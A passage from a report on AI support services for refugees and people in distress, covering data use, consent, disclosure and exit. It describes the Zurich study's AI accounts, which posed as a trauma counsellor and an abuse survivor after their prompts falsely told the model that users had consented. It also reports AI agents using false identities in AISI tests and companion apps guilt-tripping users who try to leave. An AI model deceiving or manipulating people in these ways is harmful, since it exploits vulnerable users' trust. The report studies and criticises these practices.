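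The operator of an AI support service holds the same kind of records. A promise not to train AI models on them therefore needs to cover the operator's own side businesses as well as its model supplier. Otherwise, the promise would not cover a spin-off that the operator's founders set up five years later.

### Karim and the argument about experiments

In some cases the operator wants to learn how people react to a new product or message. In March 2016 the American start-up X2AI launched Karim, a chatbot that offered psychological support in Arabic to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. The company reportedly tried Karim on 60 people, mostly men and boys. *Nonhuman humanitarianism* (Madianou, 2021) uses the pilot to argue that technology projects in aid often take more from refugees than they give.

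Madianou, a media researcher, argues that aid agencies extract data because donors want proof of results. She and her colleagues found that after Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines, agencies set up text message hotlines to listen to survivors but used them mainly to document their own work for donors. Messages that didn't fit an agency's own project often got no answer. One aid worker called chatbots and feedback apps "sucking apps", because they suck from communities.

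Madianou also argues that companies benefit from testing products on people in need, even if they sell those people nothing, because they can improve the product and get publicity. Karim, for example, got X2AI coverage in the New Yorker and the Guardian, which its other products might not have done. Madianou connects this testing with a longer history in which scientists used colonies as laboratories.

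Her most damaging point about Karim is a comparison with Tess, the fuller chatbot from which X2AI derived it. Tess was meant to supplement a therapist, but X2AI introduced Karim without providing therapists alongside it. The refugees therefore got a reduced version with less supervision, although many of them had lived through a war. The shortage of therapists in Lebanon was a reason to try a chatbot, but it also meant nobody was there to help if the chatbot failed.

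In press coverage at the time, X2AI presented Karim as a source of help and support rather than treatment, which was probably a fair description of what the software could do. But a man who tells a chatbot about his dead brother may not notice the distinction. The distinction also makes it easier for a company to omit the safeguards that treatment would require.

The argument about data is weaker for Karim than for the typhoon hotlines. Madianou points out that the chatbot ran on services such as Facebook Messenger, which left the refugees' messages with an outside company, but she doesn't show that X2AI sold or misused them. Her 45 interviews were with aid workers, donors, developers and other professionals, so they don't show what the 60 Syrians believed they were taking part in or whether Karim helped them.

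Starting with a small pilot is sensible, because a company that offered an untested chatbot to a million refugees would deserve far more criticism. UNHCR piloted a chatbot with Facebook in Jordan in 2017 and 2018, found legal and data protection problems, and withdrew it. Whether a pilot protects people depends on how closely someone supervises it and whether the operator is willing to drop the product.

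### Koko's AI-written replies

Koko is a non-profit service where people in distress get short supportive messages from other users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which human helpers could edit before sending. Morris wrote that people rated these messages higher than messages that humans wrote alone, and that response times fell by half.

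He added that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, because simulated empathy felt empty. Koko soon removed the feature. Many readers took the posts to mean that Koko had experimented on people in distress without telling them.

Morris replied that they had misunderstood him. He said Koko hadn't paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge, that people had opted in, and that everyone knew about the feature while it was live. This seems to conflict with his statement that people "learned" about the machine later. The helpers may have known from the start, since they chose whether to use a draft. The people who received the messages may have understood this less clearly or only afterwards, and for a person in distress, her understanding when she read the reply is what matters.

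Koko gained faster replies and a test of a possible product. If Morris's description is right, the case suggests that part of the comfort came from believing that another person had taken the time to write. But he reported it in a few posts, without a study that others could check, so it's weak evidence about how people react to AI-written sympathy.

### Hidden accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the forum's members didn't know that AI had written them. The forum requires people to disclose AI-written comments, so members had good reason to think they were arguing with other people.

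The accounts also used invented identities. One posed as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another as a male survivor of statutory rape. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed a person's age, sex, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them. The instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. A model can't check such a claim, so its supplier's safeguards may fail if an operator lies to it.

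The researchers told the moderators after the experiment had ended, and the moderators informed the forum in April 2025. The researchers replied that they couldn't have tested persuasion realistically if people had known. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it and that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university said the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice wasn't binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish.

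The researchers' draft claimed that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones. The experiments described earlier, which participants had joined voluntarily, also found AI persuasive, so the question could be studied without deception. The deception did let the researchers observe people who weren't on their guard. But a false trauma counsellor could do particular damage on such a forum, because a survivor of abuse might reply with her own story, and might trust the next real counsellor less once she learned that this one was fake.

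### Impostors who offer help

Fraudsters can exploit people's trust in a service by pretending to work for it. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, FEMA, the American disaster agency, warned survivors about people who posed as its staff to obtain money or personal information. UNHCR has long warned refugees about impostors who use its name to sell places in resettlement programmes, which are free. Both agencies remind people that they never charge for help.

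Warnings of this kind don't establish that AI played any part, and people posed as aid workers long before chatbots existed. But AI could reduce the labor this fraud takes. Suppose a fraudster spends 20 minutes chatting with each person and gets 200 dollars from one in 200. He works almost 67 hours to earn 200 dollars, or about 3 dollars an hour. If a chatbot holds the same conversations for 10 cents each, he spends 20 dollars and almost none of his time to get the same 200 dollars. Refugees were poor targets for a foreign fraudster because they have little money and speak many languages, but a chatbot would remove much of that protection.

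Genuine services may unintentionally make such deception easier. When an agency gives help through a chat window, under a local name that few people can connect with it, a fake chat window looks much the same. Deception also doesn't always require a dishonest operator. In the UK AI Security Institute's test runs of July 2026, AI agents used false identities on a real person.

### How the routes differ

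The same trust can be misused in several ways, and each calls for action by a different party.

| Route | Case | What people gave | Who gained | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use of data | Crisis Text Line | Private messages | Loris, and the charity through its share | The charity's board |
| Experiment that people didn't know about or fully understand | The Zurich accounts, possibly Koko and Karim | Their reactions, and sometimes their stories | Researchers and developers | An ethics committee with the power to refuse |
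| Impersonation | False agency staff | Money, documents | The fraudster | Platforms and the real agency |
| Pressure by a third party | The Rohingya registration | Fingerprints, family details | Mainly the Bangladeshi government | UNHCR, by keeping aid and return separate |

Crisis Text Line refused to sell its data for cash but accepted a share in the company that used it, so "resale" would be slightly wrong. Taking a share instead of cash made little difference to the texters, but it made the arrangement easier for a well-meaning board to approve.

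Careful users can partly protect themselves against impostors by calling the agency or asking a neighbour who has dealt with it. These checks wouldn't have helped the Rohingya refugees or the texters, because UNHCR and Crisis Text Line were who they claimed to be. Advice to use only official services therefore addresses fraud but leaves the people who run those services to deal with the other risks.

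The harm can also be harder to undo when data goes to a state than when it goes to a company. Crisis Text Line could end its agreement in a day and ask the company to delete the data, but UNHCR has no comparable power over Myanmar. Operators should therefore be strictest about sharing data with states, even when a state has a better claim to it than a company does. Human Rights Watch recommends collecting data about return separately from registration, ideally with a strict barrier between the databases. This would have protected people better than a clearer question at the registration desk, where a frightened person may say yes to any question.

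An agency that withholds data from a host government risks losing that government's cooperation. Bangladesh shelters the refugees and decides what UNHCR may do in the camps. If UNHCR had refused to take part, the government might have collected the same details itself, without issuing cards stating that the holder is protected from forced return. This makes UNHCR's decision to take part easier to defend, but it doesn't excuse officers who ticked a box without asking.

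### How common this is

We can't estimate from case reports how often operators misuse people's trust, because we hear only of the cases that somebody discovers and publishes. Koko's case became public because its co-founder was pleased with the result, and one refugee found out what had happened to his data because he could read English. If four cases are known, the total is four if every case comes to light, but about 400 if only one in a hundred does. We would also need to know how many services there are and how many of them handled people's data properly.

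Even within a single case, the people investigators interview aren't a random sample. Of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed, Myanmar had cleared 21 (88%) for return, compared with only about 5% of all the people on the lists at that time. The interviews are good evidence that officers failed to get informed consent from some refugees, but they can't show whether this happened to a tenth of the refugees or to nearly all of them.

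The known cases probably also overrepresent large, well-documented organisations. Human Rights Watch could hold UNHCR to its own written policies, and boyd could describe years of board discussions. A small company that runs a chatbot for migrants may have no written policy and no board member who would write about it, so its absence from the record is very weak evidence about its conduct.

A funder or regulator could get a better estimate by choosing services at random and inspecting their data agreements, as auditors do with accounts. Outsiders can't do this alone. When Human Rights Watch asked for the agreement between UNHCR and Bangladesh, UNHCR said it needed the government's permission to release it, and the government hadn't replied by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings. Donors have more influence and could make access to such agreements a condition of their funding.

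## Consent and disclosure of who runs the service

Donors can insist on seeing a data agreement, but the people whose data it covers are usually asked only whether they agree. Operators like this question because a yes is easy to collect and leaves a record. In the Rohingya registration, consent was recorded, but most of the refugees interviewed later couldn't remember giving it.

### When a yes counts as consent

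Valid consent has four conditions. The person must be informed well enough to understand what will happen to her data and what could go wrong. She must agree to a specific use, so agreeing to a search for shelters doesn't allow the operator to train a model on her data. She must be free to refuse. And she must be able to withdraw her consent, after which the operator must stop using the data.

A careful operator can meet most of the requirements for consent by using plain language, asking separate consent questions and letting people delete their conversations. Making sure that consent is freely given is harder, because it depends on what the person thinks she would lose by refusing.

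Suppose the chatbot asks the mother on the street for the names of her relatives. Let A be the advantage the service gives her over her outside option, b any benefit she gets from sharing the names, and c the harm she expects from it. Let q be the probability, in her own mind, that she'll lose the help if she refuses. A yes is then worth A + b − c, and a no is worth (1 − q)A on average. She agrees when

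b + qA > c.

Her advantage from the service was 125 in the earlier example. If b is 5 and c is 60, she refuses when she is sure that refusing is safe, and agrees once q rises above 55/125, or 0.44. A suspicion that the operator might punish her for refusing can therefore be enough to make her agree. The man near the advice office, whose advantage was 15, refuses even if he is certain to lose the service. Both read the same form, but only his answer is evidence of what the data is worth to him.

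For the mother's consent to be free, the operator has to make refusal safe and convince her that it is. One Rohingya man agreed because he expected to lose his card otherwise, although UNHCR maintains that he wouldn't have. An operator can test for this by counting how many people refuse. If thousands agree and nobody refuses, something is probably wrong with the question. The operator can also check that people who refused got the same help as everyone else, and ask some of those who agreed what they thought would happen if they refused.

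Withdrawing consent has practical limits too. An operator can delete its own copy of a conversation, but it can't make a government delete a list of names it already has, or easily remove one person's words from a model trained on them.

### What the Red Cross handbook allows instead

The *Handbook on data protection in humanitarian action* (2024), Red Cross guidance for aid organisations edited by Marelli, also advises caution about consent. It describes consent as the most popular legal basis (a reason that data protection law accepts for handling personal data), but warns that many organisations can't rely on it for most of their work. If an organisation couldn't give the help without the data, consent can't be the basis. This rules out the button that people must press to agree before they can continue.

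The handbook also advises against relying on consent when a new technology sends data through several companies in several countries, because a person can't fully understand the risks. An AI support service for people in need will often have both problems.

An organisation can use personal data on five bases other than consent. It may do so to protect someone's vital interests, such as life, health or safety, or to carry out a humanitarian mandate in the public interest. It may also rely on its own legitimate interests if the person's rights don't outweigh them. The last two bases, a contract and a legal obligation, mostly concern staff and suppliers, although a government can also use a legal obligation to demand data about aid recipients. Under the handbook, an organisation facing such a demand should consider whether the country respects the rule of law and whether disclosure could lead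 to persecution.

Whichever of these bases it relies on, the organisation still has to explain what it does with the data, let people object and assess the risks beforehand. The data must also be necessary, not just convenient. In one example, an organisation sends its personnel files to an outside company, and the handbook treats this as a convenience that the employment contract doesn't justify. A charity that sends users' messages to a commercial model supplier should probably ask whether it needs to or just finds it convenient.

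The alternatives to consent also have weaknesses. Legitimate interest can include making an organisation's work more efficient, and an operator could try to use that to justify a wide range of data uses. A person who objects may have to give an adequate justification, which may be hard for someone who simply has a bad feeling about a form. The organisation can also continue if another basis requires the data.

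CartONG, a French non-profit that supports aid organisations with data, warns in its training document *Legal bases for Data processing* that an organisation can't use vital interest as its legal ground for processing health data if the person is capable of consenting. A hungry woman who mentions her HIV medicine can legally consent, but she may not be free to refuse. In that case, the operator needs a legal ground other than vital interest or consent. The simplest solution may be to let her ask about clinics without storing what she said about her health.

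### The charge of paternalism

An adult who has crossed three borders might reasonably resent an organisation that considers her too needy to decide for herself. Legal bases other than consent let the organisation decide, although it has an interest in getting the data and may know less than she does about the danger, such as who is looking for her. A woman who wrote to a crisis line might also want her messages to help train counsellors, and a rule against asking for consent would take that choice away from her.

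Consent is meaningful for optional uses of a recipient's data, such as a fundraising story or a research project, if she can refuse without losing anything, and especially if the operator asks after it has given the help. Consent is much less meaningful for data that the service can't work without. Signing a form for that data gives her no extra control, and the operator can later use her signature to argue that she accepted the risk.

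Users are better off if they can refuse a question and still get an answer. For example, a shelter search can work with the name of a town instead of the user's exact location. Limits on what the service collects and how long it keeps it protect users even if they misunderstood what they were agreeing to. At 1,000 conversations a day, a leak could expose about 365,000 conversations if the service keeps them for 12 months, but about 30,000 if it deletes them after 30 days.

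Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, want enforceable legal duties, including duties to collect little data, delete it on time and review who has had access to it. They also want organisations to decide, before they switch a system on, who can refuse a use and who gets a remedy. This requires an outside reviewer who can stop a project, unlike the ethics committee in the Zurich experiment, whose advice wasn't binding.

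A signature is therefore a poor substitute for these protections, but having the protections is no reason to stop consulting people. The mother may know, for example, that a certain hostel belongs to her husband's cousin, which no reviewer would think to ask about.

### Four things a user might want to know

People who can't refuse a service can still use it more safely if they know what it is. The question "Who is behind this?" has at least four separate answers, and an operator can give one while hiding the others.

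A person using the service may want to know that she is talking to an AI, because this affects how she treats an address it gives her or sympathy it expresses. She may want the operator's name so that she can judge its motives and complain to it. Knowing the supplier and funders would help her notice that two services share a model, or that a funder has an interest in her answers. She may also want to know who receives what she says, which for a refugee can matter more than the other three together.

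The British government publishes standard records about the algorithms it uses. The Government Digital Service's October 2025 record for its chatbot, *GOV.UK Chat*, does well on the first two disclosures and less well on the others.

| Disclosure | What GDS published | What a user couldn't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | An introduction tells new users this and warns them about mistakes | Nothing important |
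| Who operates it | GDS, its AI team, the responsible director's post and an email address | Where to turn if a wrong answer costs her money |
| Who supplies and funds it | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, running on Amazon's servers | What the government pays, and what Anthropic gains from the arrangement |
| Where the data goes | An encrypted Amazon database for 12 months, and Google's BigQuery for analysis | How long the copies in BigQuery last, and whether the police could demand the questions |

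The form's entry for third parties names only Anthropic, while Amazon and Google appear later, in the technical description. GDS states that it has no data sharing agreements and that no third party had access to data for developing the chatbot. Encryption adds some protection, but as Vinck and Pham point out, a model has to work on readable text, so the data can be exposed during processing.

The chatbot also rejects a question if it finds a pattern typical of common personal data, such as a phone number, a card number or the @ sign in an email address. This check would miss "I overstayed my visa and I'm living at my sister's in Leeds", which contains no such pattern but is far more dangerous to the writer than an email address. A later check may keep personal details out of the answer, but by then the operator has already stored the question.

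The record describes a four-week test with up to 2,000 users, not the service that the government launched in May 2026. It is still much more detailed than what most operators publish. GDS gives the exact version of the model, so a researcher can work out which earlier tests apply. But few people facing eviction will read about a "PostgreSQL Database". The record is useful mainly to journalists, auditors and advice workers, and people using the chat need something much shorter.

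### A notice for a text message

A single text message holds 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet. An invented charity could fit the four disclosures into it like this:

> This is an AI. Harbour Aid runs it, Acme makes it, and Norway pays. Harbour and Acme keep chats for 30 days. No name is needed. Text 1 for a person, 2 for more.

That comes to 149 characters. If she texts 2, she would receive the details, including the countries where the companies store the chats. A single message in Arabic script holds only 70 characters, so the translation would probably take two or three messages. The operator should put the information that matters most to its users in the first one. For people who fear a government, the most important information may be who can see the chat.

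Every word of the notice also has to be true. "No name needed" is false if the service asks for a name three messages later, and "kept for 30 days" is false if a backup lasts a year. Writing the notice is therefore an easy way for the operator to check its own practices, because an operator that can't say in one line who keeps the chats and for how long may not know.

A notice naming the charity that runs a service can also cause harm if it stays saved on the user's phone. If a woman's violent partner finds a message from a women's shelter on her phone, he learns what she was looking for. In Sudan, armed men have searched volunteers' phones for evidence against them. Services for people in such danger could disclose who runs them on a web page or by voice, and leave the charity's name out of the message history.

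### What disclosure does to trust

Operators have a selfish reason to avoid notices that disclose AI use. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants consistently put less trust in someone who admitted using AI. The underlying paper, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that this happened whether the admission was voluntary or compulsory and however the person worded it. A favourable attitude to technology made the loss of trust smaller but didn't remove it. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

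Disclosure preserves more of an operator's trust than silence only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 25. Silence then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 10/25, or 40%. An investor with a lawyer may well find out who runs a service, but a refugee who writes to a chatbot in her third language probably won't. Operators therefore have the most to gain from silence when their users are least able to bear the consequences, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

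These experiments mostly concern people whose work others expect to be human. A label seems to change very little when people already know they are talking to a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade people with facts and keep this goal secret.

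| What people saw | Shift towards the campaign's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label and instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed even though almost everyone who saw it remembered it. In all three groups, 98–99% of people said they had talked with an AI chatbot, so the label added no new information. People who read the instructions, which did add information, argued back more in their minds and thought worse of the campaign.

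An operator that wants something from its users therefore needs to add a fifth disclosure to the four. If Harbour Aid collects stories for its fundraising, it should say so when it asks for them, and add that people who refuse get the same help. It will probably collect fewer stories, but an operator has no good claim to a story that someone would withhold if she knew its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such a disclosure depends on what the operator reports, and they want it to be binding and open to audit.

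Knowing about a chatbot's behaviour doesn't always protect people from it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Stronger banners warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, and one added that this can harm relationships. People who saw these warnings trusted the chatbot slightly less, but were about as convinced that they had been right and no more willing to apologise.

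The difference between the two experiments may be smaller than it looks. The strongest banner reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.09 standard deviations, but the uncertainty runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so a small benefit is possible. The campaign's instructions reduced persuasion by 0.25. The campaign's card also revealed what the chatbot was doing in that conversation, while the banner only mentioned what it might do. Still, an operator whose chatbot flatters people should change the chatbot rather than rely on a banner, for example by making it ask questions before it takes sides.

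The timing of disclosure also seems to matter. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who used an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics rated its intentions as less good than other participants did, by 0.84 standard deviations. After everyone was told the chatbot's real aim at the end, those who hadn't used the interface still rated its advice higher than those who had. A privacy page that someone finds a week later may therefore come too late to undo their first impression.

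A short notice may work better than a long one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes an experiment in which 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. People checked sources more often with either disclosure, but their trust fell only with the detailed one. The study was small and tested news articles, so it is weak evidence for a refugee service. If the result holds there, a one-line notice would lead people to check more without making them afraid to use the service.

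### Replies that a person and an AI write together

A label is most informative when the user can't guess who wrote a reply, as with Signpost's edited drafts or the messages on Koko.

*PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool for volunteers who reply to people in distress in online mental health communities. The tool can draft a reply or suggest changes to the volunteer's own. Fifteen people tried it on real posts and then gave interviews. Several found it easier to reply at all, which matters in communities where many members want to help but don't know what to say. They felt a reply was their own if they had written first and used the AI afterwards, but some felt like proofreaders when the AI wrote first.

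One participant, a community moderator, feared that a suicidal person who discovered that a reply was AI-written might conclude that the helper "couldn't even be bothered" to write. Others expected readers to begin doubting every kind message, even those from people who had never used the tool, an effect the researchers call authorship spillover.

Labels could limit readers' suspicion that a reply came from an AI. Suppose an AI drafted 30 of 100 replies. Without labels, a reader has to assume a 30% chance that any given reply is an AI draft. If volunteers honestly label 27 of the 30, only 3 of the 73 unlabelled replies are AI drafts, or about 4%. Most of the benefit goes to the volunteers who wrote their own replies.

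A single "AI" label would be too crude because it would treat a volunteer who accepted one suggested phrase the same as one who posted a whole AI draft unread. Kim and colleagues suggest distinguishing between AI-generated, AI-revised and lightly assisted replies. For a support service, stating whether a person checked the reply would be more useful, since a user with an appeal deadline cares more about that than about who worded it. The service could include this information with each message, because the same conversation may pass from an AI to a caseworker and back.

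The interviews can't show how people in distress would react. A few participants had sought help in support communities, but in the study they all wrote replies and could only imagine receiving one. Some communities also refused to let the researchers recruit there, so the participants were probably friendlier to AI than the people the replies were meant to help.

### When a name puts people in danger

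Operators cannot always safely make the second disclosure, their name. In some places, a local group that runs a chatbot for refugees would put its members at risk of arrest by the police or a militia if it identified itself.

Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026), in *AMINA*, studied charities that Iranian emigrants run from Canada, Europe and the United States, often to help people in Iran. They interviewed 27 members of 17 groups, only five of which were formally registered. One woman gave up on registering after a lawyer told her that the requirements became stricter once the word "Iran" appeared in the file. Unregistered groups can't use many donation platforms or appear in charity directories. Being visible is also risky, because groups face false accusations of links with the Iranian government. One group asked members who wear headscarves, including its own president, to stay away from public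 events.

The researchers then designed an AI assistant, AMINA, to help such groups and their donors. It would show government-registered groups alongside others tagged "community verified", a tag they earn through endorsements from people and established charities. The public could give each group separate ratings for qualities such as openness and results. Seven people tried a mock-up with scripted answers. They mostly liked the tag, but one warned that it could help swindlers and money launderers.

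Mokhberi and colleagues accept that there will always be a trade-off, since strict checks shut out honest groups that can't get documents, while loose checks leave donors with the risk of fraud. They suggest building trust in stages, in which a new group can first show its profile and may take donations only after the community has endorsed it for some time. An AI support service could work the same way. A new local group might start by publishing clinic hours, and ask for names or locations only after others have vouched for it over a long period.

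Endorsements add little unless they are independent. Ten endorsements from one family are closer to one independent endorsement than to ten, just as several chatbots running the same model are closer to one adviser than to several. Publishing who vouches for whom could show the authorities which people know each other, so the service should publish the endorsement of a well-known body and keep the rest of the chain private.

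Naming local operators can put them at risk, but users still need somebody to hold responsible, such as an international partner that is safe to name. The notice could read "Harbour Aid runs this with a local partner whose name we keep private for its safety", and an outside reviewer could check who the partner is. A fraudster could copy that sentence, so people also need a way to confirm it with someone they already trust, such as a nurse at a clinic. AMINA's researchers didn't interview aid recipients, and we don't know whom recipients would trust to confirm it.

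### What the law requires

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies and organisations that offer a system for free. A charity that builds a chatbot on a rented model and offers it under its own name in Italy is therefore covered, but it probably wouldn't be if it offered the service only in Iraq.

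The first paragraph of Article 50 probably doesn't apply when a caseworker sends a reply that an AI drafted, because the user is arguably interacting with the caseworker. The law may therefore not require a label on such replies, even though the label would tell readers something they didn't know. It does require one on obvious chatbots, where the label seems to change little.

Article 50 also doesn't require the chatbot to name its operator. But under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the person or organisation that decides how to use personal data must disclose their identity and contact details, why they use the data, how long they keep it and who receives it. However, an operator may list recipients by category, such as "IT service providers", rather than by name, and doesn't have to mention its funders. UN agencies and the International Committee of the Red Cross have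 legal immunities and follow their own data protection rules, so a user may not be able to take them to an ordinary court.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system aims to distort the person's behaviour substantially, or has that effect, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers charities and governments as well as companies.

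A chatbot that exploited a homeless mother's situation to get her to reveal where her relatives were hiding could well fall under this ban. One that nudged her into giving a story for fundraising probably wouldn't, because the harm would be too small or too hard to prove. The list of vulnerabilities also doesn't include distress itself. A bereaved man with a good income and no disability may be just as easy to exploit for a few months, but to be covered he would have to argue that his grief counts as a social situation.

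California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. California's Senate Bill 243 covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts bots used only for customer service. The operator must tell people that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default repeat the disclosure every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

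New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, along with a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts. It applies only to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law therefore doesn't cover a chatbot without memory, although in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, memory made little difference to how attached people became.

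Neither law has a general exemption for charities. A non-profit chatbot that offers company to lonely people could be covered in both states, while a shelter finder or a benefits assistant almost certainly isn't, however desperate its users are. Both laws require the operator to disclose what the chatbot is, but not who funds it or what else the funders want.

All of these laws still apply to an operator who deliberately hides, but regulators must identify the operator before they can enforce them. A man who gave his passport number to a fake aid chatbot can't tell a regulator whom to investigate. The messaging company that carried the chat may be the only party able to trace the account, but neither Article 50 nor the two state laws require it to check who is behind an offer of help.

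## Exit options and what happens when a service ends

A user who can't find out who runs a service can still protect herself if she can leave it. She may want to end a conversation, get the same help from a person instead of the AI, or take her records to another provider. If the operator closes the service, what happens to the people who still need it depends on whether the operator planned for them. An operator can make one of these exits easy and neglect the others. For example, anyone can quickly close GOV.UK Chat, but the chatbot can't yet hand a conversation to an adviser.

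### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the app a chance to talk them out of leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond. A language model played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then announcing that it was leaving, 200 times on each app. The researchers counted replies that used guilt, hooks or pressure to keep the user talking.

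| App | Share of goodbyes that met with manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The result for Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. The companies behind the other apps may not have asked for this behaviour. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, and a character written for drama may try to stop people from leaving. But the companies earn more when people stay longer, so they have little reason to stop it.

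To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Needy, pressuring or forceful replies kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. They describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, which makes 82 extra seconds sound like more than it is. Still, the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes and had no reason to care about it.

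Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed after saying they were leaving. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. For all five tactics, anger helped explain why people wrote more but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they sent short, irritated answers. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. When the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm, a third reacted with hostility.

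In another experiment, people who read a needy or forceful reply said they would be much more likely to give up the app than those who read a neutral one. People who read the "one more thing" reply were no more likely to say so, although that reply was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation. An operator that waits for complaints will therefore probably never hear about it.

A support service sometimes has a good reason to delay a user who is leaving. If a woman has just written that her partner threatened her, the chatbot should ask whether she has somewhere safe to sleep and give her a number to call. That message gives her something to use after she leaves, unlike a hook, which withholds something to keep her in the conversation. The chatbot should ask only once, and an operator can check its records for people who had to say twice that they were going.

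### Refusing the AI and reaching a person

When the British government launched GOV.UK Chat, it promised in a press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, that helplines would remain available to people who need them. It also presented the chatbot as a way to avoid calling a helpline. Some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and the release cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions.

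However, a chatbot that answers half the questions may remove less than half the work. Suppose a helpline takes 100 calls an hour, of which 50 are simple and last 5 minutes, and 50 are complicated and last 15. Staff spend 1,000 minutes on them. If the chatbot takes every simple call, 750 minutes of work remain. If a manager sees that calls have halved and cuts the staff by half, only 500 minutes of staff time are left for that work. The line would still be officially open, but people with complicated problems would wait longer than before.

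In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, Lizzie Cho, who runs a community charity in west London, expects the chatbot to help many people but fears that it may exclude the poorest, who have the most urgent needs. The chatbot works only in English and on fairly recent phones. Amnesty International UK says in the same article that the government should improve its human services whatever happens with the chatbot.

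Human handover lets people refuse the AI in the middle of a conversation. Users can tell little from a button offering a person about who will answer. It might be a volunteer who reads from the same articles as the chatbot, or a caseworker who can book a bed, correct a record or extend a deadline. Somebody who disputes a decision needs a person with the power to change it. Operators could publish how often a handover changes the outcome. If 500 people a month ask for a human and none of them gets a different result, the staff probably lack the power to change decisions.

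People also need to reach staff quickly, and even a small staff shortage eventually causes a long wait. If 100 people a day ask to speak to a person and the staff can deal with 90, the queue grows by ten a day. After 30 working days, 300 people are waiting, which is more than three days' work. A three-day wait may be acceptable for a question about a residence permit, but a mother who needs a bed tonight has to be helped first. Sorting messages by urgency, as SignpostChat does, helps only if someone is free to answer the urgent ones.

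### Giving the chatbot to the caseworker

In another design, the client talks to a person from the start and the AI advises that person, so no handover is needed. Nava, an American public benefit company, built such a chatbot for caseworkers who help people apply for benefits. It retrieves programme rules from vetted sources, links to them, and indicates when it has no answer. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes two tests of the chatbot. The team includes academics from Georgetown and Cornell Tech, but Nava's own staff led the evaluation.

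The first test was a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers, who answered invented client questions based on real ones. Seeing the chatbot's answers improved their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions. If the 40% is a relative gain, a caseworker who would have got 50 of 100 questions right would get 70 right with the chatbot's answers. The trial showed caseworkers these answers without their having to ask, so it couldn't show whether they would consult the chatbot when busy.

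The second test suggests that many caseworkers wouldn't use the chatbot, or wouldn't use it often. For 14 weeks, 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County had access to it. About 65% used it, and they sent an average of 14 questions each, or one a week. Use declined over time, perhaps because the caseworkers had learned the answers or because they didn't find the chatbot worth using. The team also tested whether the chatbot reduced caseworkers' burden, but the results were inconclusive because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey.

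Even so, the design has an advantage for clients. The chatbot wrote at the level of the last years of American high school, well above the recommended reading level, so many clients would have struggled with its answers. A caseworker can put the answers into simpler words, notice when a client looks confused, and ask about changes at home, such as a husband who moved out last month. If the chatbot is shut down, the client can still talk to the same caseworker.

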